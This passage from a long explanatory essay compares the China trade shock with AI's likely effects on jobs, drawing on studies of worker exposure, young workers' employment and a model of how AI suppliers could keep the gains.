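Exports to China alone offset much less. When Autor and colleagues subtracted them from imports, the effect on manufacturing employment shrank by about a quarter, from 0.60 to 0.45 points. The effect of cheaper Chinese inputs is more disputed. Bertrand cites a 2018 study by Wang and others which found that American firms added more jobs thanks to these inputs than were lost to competition. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites other work that found no such gain in the United States but did find one in Japan.

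Jobs also shifted from manufacturing to services within companies. Using confidential Census records, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors found that much of the manufacturing job loss occurred in large multinational firms that were adding service jobs at the same time. Such a firm might close a factory and hire designers. The new jobs were usually in different places from the factory jobs and required different qualifications.

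Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States because they sold much more to China, and Japanese regions that specialised in industries with fast-growing Chinese imports gained jobs. The American losses therefore depended partly on what the country could sell in return, and did not follow automatically from the arrival of a cheap new producer. For AI, the equivalent question is what the new producer, or its owners, will buy.

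### Towns that recovered without their workers

Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010. China's manufactured exports grew over 8 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's from 2001 to 2010, but slightly slower than the rest of the world's from 2010 to 2018. If local economies recover once a shock ends, the exposed zones should have caught up.

They had not done so by 2019, according to *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021). Factory employment in these places was still falling relative to elsewhere, and 86 percent of the net loss showed up as a lower overall employment rate. The only people who left in noticeable numbers were immigrants and American-born adults aged 25 to 39. Places with few graduates or a narrow range of industries did worst. Employment in coal-mining regions was likewise still depressed more than 25 years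 after the industry began to decline in 1980.

Bertrand offers two other reasons for the slow recovery. Some production moved from China to countries such as Vietnam, so certain towns may have faced new competition after 2010. The places most exposed to China were also often hit hard by the Great Recession. Research she cites found that workers who lose a job in a mass layoff when unemployment is above 8 percent lose about twice as much income over 20 years as those laid off when it is below 6 percent. The China shock may therefore be a poor guide to how long the damage would last if AI displaced workers in a strong labour market.

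The 2025 study separates what happened to places from what happened to the people who had worked in them. The economists linked employers' records to census and tax data to follow the same workers from 2000 to 2019 in 43 states. The table compares a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with an average zone. The first three rows are percentages of the working-age population in 2000, and the last row uses the population of the year in question.

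| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −1.4 | About −1 |

By 2019 the exposed places had more than replaced the jobs they lost, but their employment rate was still lower because their population had grown faster than their employment. This explains why the 2021 study, which measured employment rates, found no recovery.

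The new jobs were mostly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, and they went largely to newcomers, many of them immigrants or young people starting their first jobs. For every 100 people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000, the extra exposure meant that about 1.2 fewer still had a factory job in the same zone in 2019, and 1.6 fewer had a job of any kind in another zone. About 2.5 more had found other work locally, often for less pay. Autor and colleagues conclude that these workers, on average, did not recover as the places did.

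Figures for a town or a country can therefore return to normal even if the people who lost their jobs never recover. Slok's forecast that AI will create enough new jobs to keep unemployment down could come true while displaced office workers remain worse off. Finding out whether they have recovered will require tracking the same individuals over time.

### The help they received

If laid-off workers had found new jobs as quickly as economists expected, the harm would have been shared widely, as slightly lower wages for everyone with similar skills. A government that expected this outcome had little reason to prepare for towns that lost their main employers.

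Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for people who lost their jobs to imports, was tiny. For every $1,000 of extra imports per worker in an area, the programme paid out 23 cents more per resident, while federal disability insurance paid out $8.40 more. Most people who start receiving disability insurance never work again. The programme's training budget was $220 million a year for most of the 2000s. In 2007 that came to less than $1,700 for each newly eligible worker, according to Bertrand.

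Autor told Mounk that the United States had "bungled" its policy. Labour-intensive manufacturing would have shrunk anyway over a couple of decades, he said, but the government could have slowed the change and offered wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. He added that Congress no longer funds Trade Adjustment Assistance.

People who lose work to AI start with even less government support. Bertrand notes that politicians offered help to workers hurt by trade partly to win votes for trade agreements. They have no such reason to help when a private company buys labour-saving software.

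Some of the harm was to health. Autor described research by his colleague Amy Finkelstein that linked manufacturing job losses during NAFTA and the China shock to higher death rates among men below retirement age. Job losses outside manufacturing showed no such link, so this part of the warning may not apply to office work, though nobody has studied AI layoffs for long enough to know.

### Political effects

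In 2020 Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi reported strong but not definitive evidence that import competition also changed how Americans voted. They applied the same measure of exposure to elections between 2000 and 2016. Exposed places became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress and moved towards the Republican candidate in presidential elections. Conservative Republicans gained in exposed places where most residents were white, left-wing Democrats gained where most were not, and moderate Democrats lost in both. Fox News also won a larger share of the television audience in exposed places.

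Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2018) found a comparable shift in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007. Districts in regions more exposed to Chinese imports voted more for nationalist and radical-right parties. These countries had very different party systems and welfare states, so American politics alone probably doesn't explain the American result.

The change in who works in these towns may have added to the resentment. By 2019, the odds that a worker was an American-born white man without a degree had fallen by about 6 percent in a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average, relative to other zones. Autor and colleagues suggest this may help explain why such men feel trade has taken away their traditional place in the labour market.

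Pierce and Schott, with Yi Che, Yi Lu and Zhigang Tao, found, however, that counties more exposed to PNTR at first gave a larger share of their votes to Democrats. In those years Democrats in Congress were more likely than Republicans to vote for limits on imports and for economic assistance. Losing work to a cheap new producer seems to have made people look for a party that promised protection, and which party that was changed over time.

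## The case that AI reaches different workers and places

Chinese imports did lasting damage in the United States partly because the losses fell on a small number of towns, where laid-off workers had few other employers and mostly did not move away. Autor, who documented much of that damage, expects AI to displace many people too, but in a different pattern.

### Autor's three differences

In *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, Gardels reports a conversation in which Autor compared the two shocks. Autor sees one similarity, that both are large changes that can happen quickly, and three differences.

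Chinese competition hit places that specialised in labour-intensive goods such as furniture, clothing and plastic dolls, whereas AI will affect workers almost everywhere. Autor cites clerical work as a precedent. The United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs, he said, but nobody talks about a "clerical shock", because no American city specialised in clerical work.

Chinese competition also wiped out entire industries at once. Autor expects AI to change the tasks within jobs, and to create some lines of work and eliminate others, without putting industries out of business. A shoe factory that closes lays off its bookkeeper and security guard along with its shoemakers, while an insurer that automates part of its claims work still employs the rest of its staff.

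Finally, Autor expects many firms to welcome AI, because it cuts their costs instead of undercutting their prices. He still expects it to displace workers, but Rogelberg quotes him as saying that the displacement will have "a very different texture". Workers may have fewer allies this time. Shoe manufacturers and their employees both wanted protection from Chinese shoes, but an employer that profits from AI has no reason to help its staff resist it.

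Scattered job losses, such as those among clerical workers, harm local shops and schools less than a factory closure does, but they can be just as painful for the workers, and governments are less likely to notice them.

### Measuring who is exposed

In June 2026 Adam Ozimek, Jason Harrison and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, compared the people and places most exposed to AI with those most exposed to the China shock. They conclude in *AI versus the China Shock* that AI threatens the kinds of people and places that came through the China shock well.

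One measure of a worker's exposure to China is the rise in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007 as a share of their industry's output. By this measure, about 82 percent of American workers, including everyone outside manufacturing, had no exposure. Another 14 percent worked in industries where the rise was below 15 percentage points. The remaining 5 percent or so worked in industries where it was 15 points or more. This group included about 6 million people, about a third of all manufacturing workers. The rise was 15 points in tyres, 54 in computers, 70 in toys and sporting goods, and 77 in footwear.

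For AI, they used ratings that Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors published in 2024. Human experts and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether AI, with extra software if necessary, could at least halve the time needed for each task in an occupation. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that pass this test. If seven of an analyst's ten tasks pass, the analyst is 70 percent exposed, even if no company has yet used AI for any of them.

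Nobody knows how many of a worker's tasks AI must be able to do before the job is at risk, so the think tank tried several cutoffs. The table gives the widest and the narrowest.

| | Highly exposed to Chinese imports | At least half of tasks exposed to AI | At least 90 percent of tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% | Under 1% |
| Share who are in the top third of earners | About 33% | 43% | Nearly 67% |
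| Workers with an advanced degree, for every 10 with a high school diploma or less | 1 | 11 | 30 or so |

Ozimek said on *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), an episode of the think tank's podcast The New Bazaar, that around 60 percent of the workers most exposed to China had no education beyond high school. In the widest AI group the figure is 17 percent. Part of the gap exists because Americans in general had less education in the early 1990s. But the China group was also 10 percentage points more likely than the workforce of its day to have no education beyond high school, while the AI groups are 14 to 24 points less likely than the workforce of 2021–22.

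Exposure to AI is also spread more evenly across the country than exposure to Chinese imports was. The ten commuting zones most exposed to China averaged 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, and the next 40 averaged 3.2 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average, and their residents are better educated than most Americans. Layoffs and business closures end roughly 30 million American jobs every year, and most of the people who lose them find other work. The Economic Innovation Group argues that the labor market would have absorbed the few million jobs lost to China in the same way if the losses had been spread evenly across the country.

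### Who recovered from the China shock

The case for optimism depends on workers as well as places, because education and pay strongly affected how individuals fared. Over 16 years, low-wage manufacturing workers in highly exposed industries lost about 1.2 times their initial annual earnings relative to comparable workers in less exposed industries, or about $30,000 for someone who started on $25,000 a year. Middle-wage workers lost much less, and the best-paid third lost essentially nothing.

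Well-paid workers tended to leave threatened firms and industries early. Low-paid workers were more likely to stay until a mass layoff, and then took worse jobs or stopped working. Ozimek said on The New Bazaar that many of those who found new jobs went into other manufacturing industries just as exposed to Chinese imports.

Other downturns followed a similar pattern. The economist Danny Yagan found that the workers with the highest earnings before the Great Recession were the least likely to be jobless in 2015, long after it ended. Since 1940, the least educated third of American workers have always had a higher unemployment rate than the most educated third, usually at least twice as high.

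Educated places also did better. Raleigh, North Carolina, and San Jose, California, were among the areas most exposed to Chinese imports, and Ozimek says both did fine. He credits skilled residents, who start businesses and find new uses for the buildings and workers that a declining industry leaves behind.

### What the exposure ratings leave out

When the podcast's host, Cardiff Garcia, suggested that measuring exposure to AI was guesswork, Ozimek replied that it "definitely" was. He prefers the Eloundou ratings because they cover what AI could do, not only what companies already use it for. But people rating tasks in the GPT-4 period had to imagine later systems, which improved quickly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that AI performance on software engineering tests rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024.

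Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, thinks that AI can now do much of the work of highly trained economists. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now produce most of what the council's staff of about 35 produced when he ran it. He also believes that AI, directed by senior economists, could do 95 percent of the work he did as a junior staffer there in the 1990s. This is one man's judgement about one small office, and many of his former colleagues disliked it, but he knows the work from having been both a junior staffer and the chair.

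Furman also explains why ratings by occupation can mislead. The National Economic Council, another White House body, hires similar junior staff, but they spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions. He thinks most of them are safer from AI than even some senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers, who mainly analyse and write. An occupational rating would give an economist the same score at either council.

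A wide AI shock would reach many graduates, but it would also reach a larger share of Americans with little education than the China shock did, even though they make up a smaller percentage of the exposed workers. At the widest cutoff, 17 percent of the workers exposed to AI have a high school diploma or less, which is about 4.6 percent of the whole workforce. The equivalent for China is 60 percent of a much smaller group, or about 3 percent of the workforce.

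Research on workers without four-year degrees supports the same conclusion. In *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026) find that more than 15 million of these workers hold jobs that are highly exposed to AI. Nearly 11 million of them are in occupations that have traditionally led to better-paid ones. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey estimate that more than 70 percent of employment in shrinking occupations could be in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport. Their forecast also includes other kinds of automation and economic change, but it is a reason to doubt that the people with the most exposed tasks will also lose the most jobs.

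The same arithmetic weakens the comparison of places. Suppose the average commuting zone matched the country, with 5 percent of workers highly exposed to China and 27 percent exposed to AI at the widest cutoff. If the ratio of 1.2 also holds at that cutoff, about 32 percent of workers in the ten zones most exposed to AI would be in exposed occupations. In the ten zones most exposed to China, the figure would have been about 29 percent, close to the 27 percent exposed to AI in an average zone. So a wide AI shock might reach almost every town about as broadly as the China shock reached the worst-hit ones.

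Not all exposed workers lose their jobs. The Economic Innovation Group puts the jobs lost to China at 1 to 2 million, compared with 6 million highly exposed workers. If the same fraction of workers exposed to AI lost their jobs, the losses would range from a fraction of a percent of all jobs at the narrowest cutoff for exposure to 9 percent at the widest. That range is too wide to be a forecast, and the fraction could be different for AI. Some jobs could survive because of the Jevons paradox, and others as a different combination of tasks.

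### Whether displaced workers have somewhere to go

Garcia raised a better objection on the podcast, which was that educated workers adapted to past shocks, but none of those shocks specifically affected educated workers. Ozimek answered with the evidence from the Great Recession, coal mining and 80 years of unemployment figures. He added that skilled workers who lose a good job can accept a slightly worse one, whereas the only alternative for workers in the lowest jobs is unemployment.

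This only partly answers the objection. An engineer at a failing electronics factory in 2003 could move to a software company or a hospital, where demand for educated staff was growing. Ozimek himself says growth in that period favoured the top half of the workforce. Low-paid workers suffered partly because their next employer was also competing with China. If AI improves at accounting, programming and legal research at the same time, a displaced accountant who retrains as a programmer would be in the same position as a textile worker who moved to a furniture factory.

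Graduates could still take jobs that AI can't do, but they would compete with the people already in them. Autor worries about care work, security and food service, where a large supply of workers could push pay down. The most educated might recover while less educated workers bear much of the harm. Retraining may also be slow. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one in seven workers leaving declining occupations could move to a growing one with little or no retraining, and that roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

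The Economic Innovation Group considers a shock on this scale unlikely, because AI depends on hardware that takes time to build. Data centres already face political opposition, and prices of information-processing equipment have been rising at the fastest pace since 1959. Ozimek argues that replacing 5, 10 or 15 million workers would take far more computing capacity, so AI would become more expensive as firms tried to use more of it. But if better software gets more work out of each chip, firms can replace more people without waiting for new data centres.

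The think tank also expects monetary policy to help more than it did with China. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it couldn't cut rates just for a furniture town in North Carolina while the rest of the economy was doing well. If AI caused job losses everywhere, the Fed could cut rates for everyone and revive spending. That would help the shops and restaurants that laid-off office workers no longer visited, but it would do less for the office workers, since firms might spend the extra money on more AI. Ozimek suggests a wage subsidy if demand for lower-skilled workers stayed weak, and he expects the rapid growth from such powerful AI to make generous policies affordable.

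He and his co-authors concede that comparisons with the China shock would be pointless if AI upended the labour market overnight. Their reassurance therefore applies only to a shock of moderate size and speed, while much of the public worry about AI is that the shock will be larger and faster.

### Speed

Chinese goods arrived gradually compared with software. After about 16 years of rapid growth, they still made up less than 5 percent of American spending on goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 estimating that close to half of American workers used AI within three years of ChatGPT's release. But workers can use AI for tasks such as drafting an email without losing their jobs to it, so its spread is weak evidence of how fast it displaces people.

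Many economists think the displacement could also be fast. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel Prize winners, signed an open letter warning of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (quoted in ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). The four-sentence letter describes what could happen over the next ten years. It is good evidence that leading economists take a very fast shock seriously, but it includes no estimate of how likely one is.

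So far, only one group of workers exposed to AI has seen employment fall about as fast as manufacturing employment did during the China shock. American manufacturing employment fell by nearly 3 percent a year between 1999 and 2007. In the sample that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, or a little over 3 percent a year. Both declines had several causes, and the manufacturing figure covers workers of all ages.

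An occupation can often shrink by 3 percent a year without layoffs, because enough people retire or change careers that employers only have to hire fewer replacements. If it shrank faster, employers would have to lay people off, and the damage would be more like that of a factory closure.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, economists at Stanford University, use monthly records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the same Eloundou ratings as the Economic Innovation Group.

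They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment by June 2026 had fallen by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and risen by 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

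Employers hired fewer young people into these jobs, but those already in them were not losing them at an unusual rate. This makes the harm hard to see and harder to compensate. Trade Adjustment Assistance could at least identify a worker whose factory had closed, but no programme can easily identify a graduate who would have got a job if AI did not exist.

Comparing occupations controls for anything that affected all young workers equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring, but not for things that hit the exposed occupations in particular. Fortune (2026) reports that critics have proposed several of these, including higher interest rates, overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and remote work. The gap barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates or left out computer occupations, and it shrank slightly when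 they adjusted for remote work. It also kept widening after interest rates had peaked, which is hard to explain if high rates were the main cause.

Education makes much more difference. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points after the economists allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. The payroll data can't show why graduates' jobs did badly. If the reason is that AI is good at what universities teach, 18 points is the better estimate, but if graduates had other problems, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, 9 points is better.

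Some of the decline also reversed an earlier boom. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones early in the pandemic and have lost about 30 since. They had already returned to their 2018 and 2019 relative position by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so nearly all of the decline since then has taken them below it.

The best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in young workers' employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, classifies conversations by whether users hand a task over to Claude or work through it with Claude. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over. It did not follow the same pattern in occupations where people mainly use AI to help them, and employment of workers over 40 grew somewhat faster in those occupations. Remote work or interest rates would not obviously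 produce this split. It is still a correlation, and the paper describes all its results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

Economists had better tools for isolating the effects of Chinese imports than they have for AI. They could use China's sales to other rich countries and the end of the threat of higher US tariffs. AI reached every rich country at about the same time, and its arrival didn't depend on a single law. Researchers can compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but firms choose whether to adopt it, and those that do may differ in many other ways.

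The payroll results also suggest that the Economic Innovation Group's account of who is at risk and where is incomplete. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs extends to workers as old as 30, so experience may protect people without degrees less. Although exposure may be nearly even across the country, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21 percent in the West and 13 percent in the Northeast, compared with 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South.

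However, ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, and more of their staff work in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only a statistically insignificant 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services, so the payroll figures are more convincing for those industries than for the economy as a whole.

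Later data show no sudden change. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations grew 0.1 percent in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1 percent in the least exposed occupations.

### Missing white-collar jobs

A much larger number comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises the findings. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs by the report's definition, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs.

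The gap of 1.5 million is the full difference between actual employment and an earlier trend, whatever the cause, so it is not comparable with the 1.5 million lost manufacturing jobs that Autor and colleagues attributed to Chinese supply.

The decline also began in the spring of 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised their offices around it. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Their figures on job advertisements bear more directly on AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This fits the Stanford results, but the industries that adopted AI early may also have been the ones that hired too many people in 2021.

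### Studies that find little effect

If AI were shutting graduates out of work, their unemployment should rise most in summer, when new graduates look for their first jobs. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) checked this with government survey data for June, July and August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

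Comparing young graduates with older graduates, who have similar qualifications, removes the effect of problems common to all graduates. Comparing them with young people without degrees, who face the same weak market for beginners, removes the effect of slow hiring in general. But if AI also reduced hiring in either comparison group, that comparison would understate AI's effect. Three months of survey data can also miss a modest change. The study is strong evidence against a sudden collapse in graduates' job prospects in 2026 and weaker evidence against a gradual decline that began in 2023.

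Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely. The economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online professional profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to payroll records and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement may come from the data or from how each team defined a junior worker.

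Steady unemployment among graduates is compatible with the decline in the payroll records. Total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the Stanford sample fell by only 2 percent, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop isn't counted as unemployed.

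## The case that the owners of AI keep the gains

People who lose work to a cheap new producer can still gain something as shoppers if prices fall. Chinese goods got cheaper partly because many factories competed for foreign orders. New exporters supplied most of the growth in Chinese sales to the United States after 2000, so a factory that kept its cost advantage as profit risked losing customers. Far fewer companies make advanced AI systems. If they don't have to compete hard, they can charge slightly less than workers cost for the same tasks and keep most of the saving.

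### One seller of shirts

In the invented economy of Home, competing foreign factories cut the price of a shirt from 0.5 services to 0.25. Suppose instead a single foreign company sells the shirts, and it charges 0.45 for each one although it can still make them for 0.25. If everyone in Home stays employed, they produce 100 services, keep 50 and trade the rest for 111 shirts. If a tenth of working hours go idle, they produce 90 services, keep 45 and trade the rest for 100 shirts.

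| | Shirts | Services | Real income | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trade | 100 | 50 | 70.7 | |
| Many sellers, price 0.25, a tenth of hours idle | 180 | 45 | 90 | +27% |
| One seller, price 0.45, everyone in work | 111 | 50 | 74.5 | +5% |
| One seller, price 0.45, a tenth of hours idle | 100 | 45 | 67.1 | −5% |

In the last row, households have as many shirts as before trade but fewer services, so trade has made them poorer. At the competitive price, Home loses from trade only if more than about 29 of its 100 hours are idle. At a price of 0.45, that threshold falls to about 5 hours.

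The company charges this much because Home's households always spend half their income on shirts. Its revenue is therefore the same at any price, and at a higher price it has fewer shirts to make. So it raises the price until Home could make shirts just as cheaply itself. That limit was 0.5 when shirt makers earned one service an hour. If the idle shirt makers would now work for a tenth less, they could make a shirt for 0.45, and the company couldn't charge more than that.

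### AI as an imported input

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) presents a formal model in which a small country buys AI as an input from a foreign supplier. It compares the outcomes when the supplier faces competition and when it doesn't.

Their benchmark has two goods, which the country trades at world prices it can't influence. Firms make good A with skilled and unskilled labour, and good B with both kinds of labour and AI. Competition removes all profit, so the price of each good equals its cost:

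price of A = *c*ᴬ(*w*ₛ, *w*ᵤ)

price of B = *c*ᴮ(*w*ₛ, *w*ᵤ, *p*ₓ)

Here *w*ₛ and *w*ᵤ are the wages of skilled and unskilled workers, *p*ₓ is the price of AI, and *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ are the costs of making one unit of each good.

When AI gets cheaper, firms that make B earn a profit, so they expand and bid up wages until the profit is gone. But wages can't rise for both groups of workers, because A would then cost more to make than its world price. Wages must fall for the group that B relies on less than A does.

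Suppose sector A's costs are half skilled and half unskilled labour, while sector B's are 60 percent skilled labour, 20 percent unskilled labour and 20 percent AI. A 10 percent fall in the price of AI cuts B's costs by 2 percent. Profits return to zero in both sectors when the skilled wage has risen by about 5 percent and the unskilled wage has fallen by about 5 percent. The two wage changes cancel out in A, and in B they raise costs by 2 percent (0.6 × 5 − 0.2 × 5), which offsets the saving from cheaper AI. If B relied mainly on unskilled labour, unskilled workers would gain and skilled workers would lose.

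The country as a whole gains either way, because it could keep making the same goods with the same workers and pay less for its AI. For a small price cut, national income rises by the cut times the number of units the country buys, so a country that buys a million units gains about $1 million from each dollar off the price. The winners could therefore compensate the losers, as in the original shirt example.

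A rise in the price of AI has the opposite effects. If cheap AI has lowered the unskilled wage, more expensive AI raises it again, much as a tariff on Chinese shirts would help American shirt makers. Economists usually expect a more expensive input to protect the workers it replaces and make everyone else worse off.

Athey and Scott Morton look for exceptions, which they call "double harm", where displaced workers lose when AI arrives at a low price and lose again when the supplier raises the price. In the benchmark, this can happen only if B's reliance on the two kinds of labour changes direction twice as AI gets cheaper. The paper's appendix gives an example. The table shows how much of each input it takes to make one unit of output.

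| | Skilled labour | Unskilled labour | AI | Skilled per unit of unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.11 |
| Good B without AI | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Good B with some AI | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| Good B with a lot of AI | 0.15 | 0.45 | 3.50 | 0.33 |

When firms start using some AI, they need far fewer unskilled workers, and the unskilled wage falls. When AI gets cheaper still, it replaces most of the skilled workers too, leaving B with mainly unskilled labour. If the price of AI then rises a little, B shrinks and needs fewer unskilled workers. The unskilled wage can still be below its original level just after firms switch to using a lot of AI, in which case the price rise lowers it further.

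The example doesn't show that this could happen in an actual country. Both sectors can operate with everyone employed only if the country's ratio of skilled to unskilled workers lies between the ratios in A and B. The country's ratio must be below 1.11 when B uses no AI or a lot of it, but above 1.11 when B uses some. No country meets both conditions, so none could go through all three stages while keeping both sectors open and everyone employed. The case for double harm therefore depends mostly on the main model.

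### When firms replace people all at once

In the main model, both goods are nontraded, which means that each place has to produce its own, as with child care. Producing more of a good therefore lowers its price. In sector B, many firms sell different versions of the same product, and new firms enter until firms only just cover their fixed costs.

Each firm in sector B either keeps its old method, which needs skilled and unskilled workers, or adopts AI, which replaces all the unskilled ones. A firm that adopts AI pays the foreign supplier a usage fee for each unit it makes and sometimes a fixed access fee, such as an annual subscription. The displaced workers move to sector A, where each extra worker adds less to output than the one before, so their wage falls.

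The supplier can raise its fees only until firms would rather go back to the old method. Suppose that a product takes one hour of skilled work at $40 and two hours of unskilled work at $20, or $80 in all, and AI replaces the unskilled work. The first firm to adopt would pay up to $40 per unit for AI. Once its rivals have adopted as well, the unskilled wage falls to, say, $17. The old method now costs $74, so no firm will pay more than $34. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest fees that firms will accept the adoption frontier:

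highest *p*ₓ = *m* × [*F* / (*F* + φ)]^(1/(σ − 1)) − *s* × *w*ₛ

In this formula, *m* is the cost of the old method at the new wages, *F* is a firm's other fixed costs, φ is the access fee, and *s* is the skilled labour that each unit still needs. σ measures how readily customers switch between firms' versions of the product.

An access fee uses up some of what firms are willing to pay. If σ is 3 and the access fee is a quarter of a firm's other fixed costs, the highest usage fee falls from $34 to about $26. If a regulator capped the usage fee at $26, the supplier could charge this access fee instead, so Athey and Scott Morton recommend regulating both. The access fee also discourages firms from entering. If total income stays the same, sector B has a fifth fewer firms, so customers have less choice.

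The country's real income, *W*, can rise or fall overall. Its change from the world without AI (0) to the world with it (1) has three parts:

ln(*W*₁/*W*₀) = α ln(*m*₀/*m*₁) + [α/(σ − 1)] ln[*F*/(*F* + φ)] + [1 + α/(σ − 1)] ln(*Y*₁/*Y*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the costs of making a unit of B, α is the share of spending that goes to B, and *Y* is domestic income, measured in units of A. Suppose α is 0.4 and AI cuts the cost of B by 20 percent. If nothing else changed, real income would rise by about 9 percent. An access fee of the same size as before would remove about half of this gain. If domestic income also fell by 5 percent, because wages drop and the fees go abroad, the country would be nearly 2 percent poorer despite its cheaper production.

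### Double harm

Suppose a displaced worker earned $500 a week before AI. Crowding in sector A cuts this to $460, but cheaper products from sector B lower the cost of living by 4 percent, so the pay is worth about $479 at the old prices. The supplier then raises its fee, and the cost of living rises to 1 percent below its original level. Firms in B still prefer AI to people, so they don't rehire anyone. The worker still earns $460, which is now worth about $465 at the old prices.

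For the worker to lose when AI first arrives, the wage cut has to outweigh the fall in the cost of living. For the same worker to lose again when AI gets dearer, firms have to go on using it, and prices have to rise faster than the displaced workers' wage. The exact condition for this is

α × [Δln *m* − Δln *Y* / (σ − 1)] > Δln *w*ᵤ

where Δ means the change that the higher usage fee causes, and *m* is now the cost of making a unit of B with AI. The left side is the rise in the cost of living. It includes the loss of variety as income falls and firms close.

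The right side is usually positive, because more expensive AI shrinks sector B and pushes some skilled workers into sector A. If A needs both kinds of worker together, as a hospital needs both nurses and orderlies, the new arrivals make unskilled workers more valuable and raise their wage, so unskilled workers may gain from more expensive AI. If the two kinds of worker can easily do each other's jobs, the wage hardly changes, and both groups lose by roughly α times the percentage rise in B's costs. Both groups are therefore most likely to lose when households spend a lot on what AI helps to make and displaced workers compete with everyone else for the remaining jobs.

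In the benchmark model, more expensive AI protects workers because firms respond to a small price rise by hiring a few people back. This protection fails in the main model because firms adopt AI completely or not at all. They hire nobody back until the fee is high enough to make them drop AI, and the supplier does not raise it that far. If AI takes over only some of the tasks in a job, as Autor expects, firms can return work to people a little at a time, and more expensive AI would protect workers again.

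The model also leaves out how the country pays for its AI. The country sends fees abroad every year but exports nothing. A real country would have to sell something to pay them, and its gains would depend on the price it got. Athey and Scott Morton present the model as deliberately simple and as a guide to further research. It shows how a country could lose from efficient technology, but not how likely that is.

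### How much competition AI companies face

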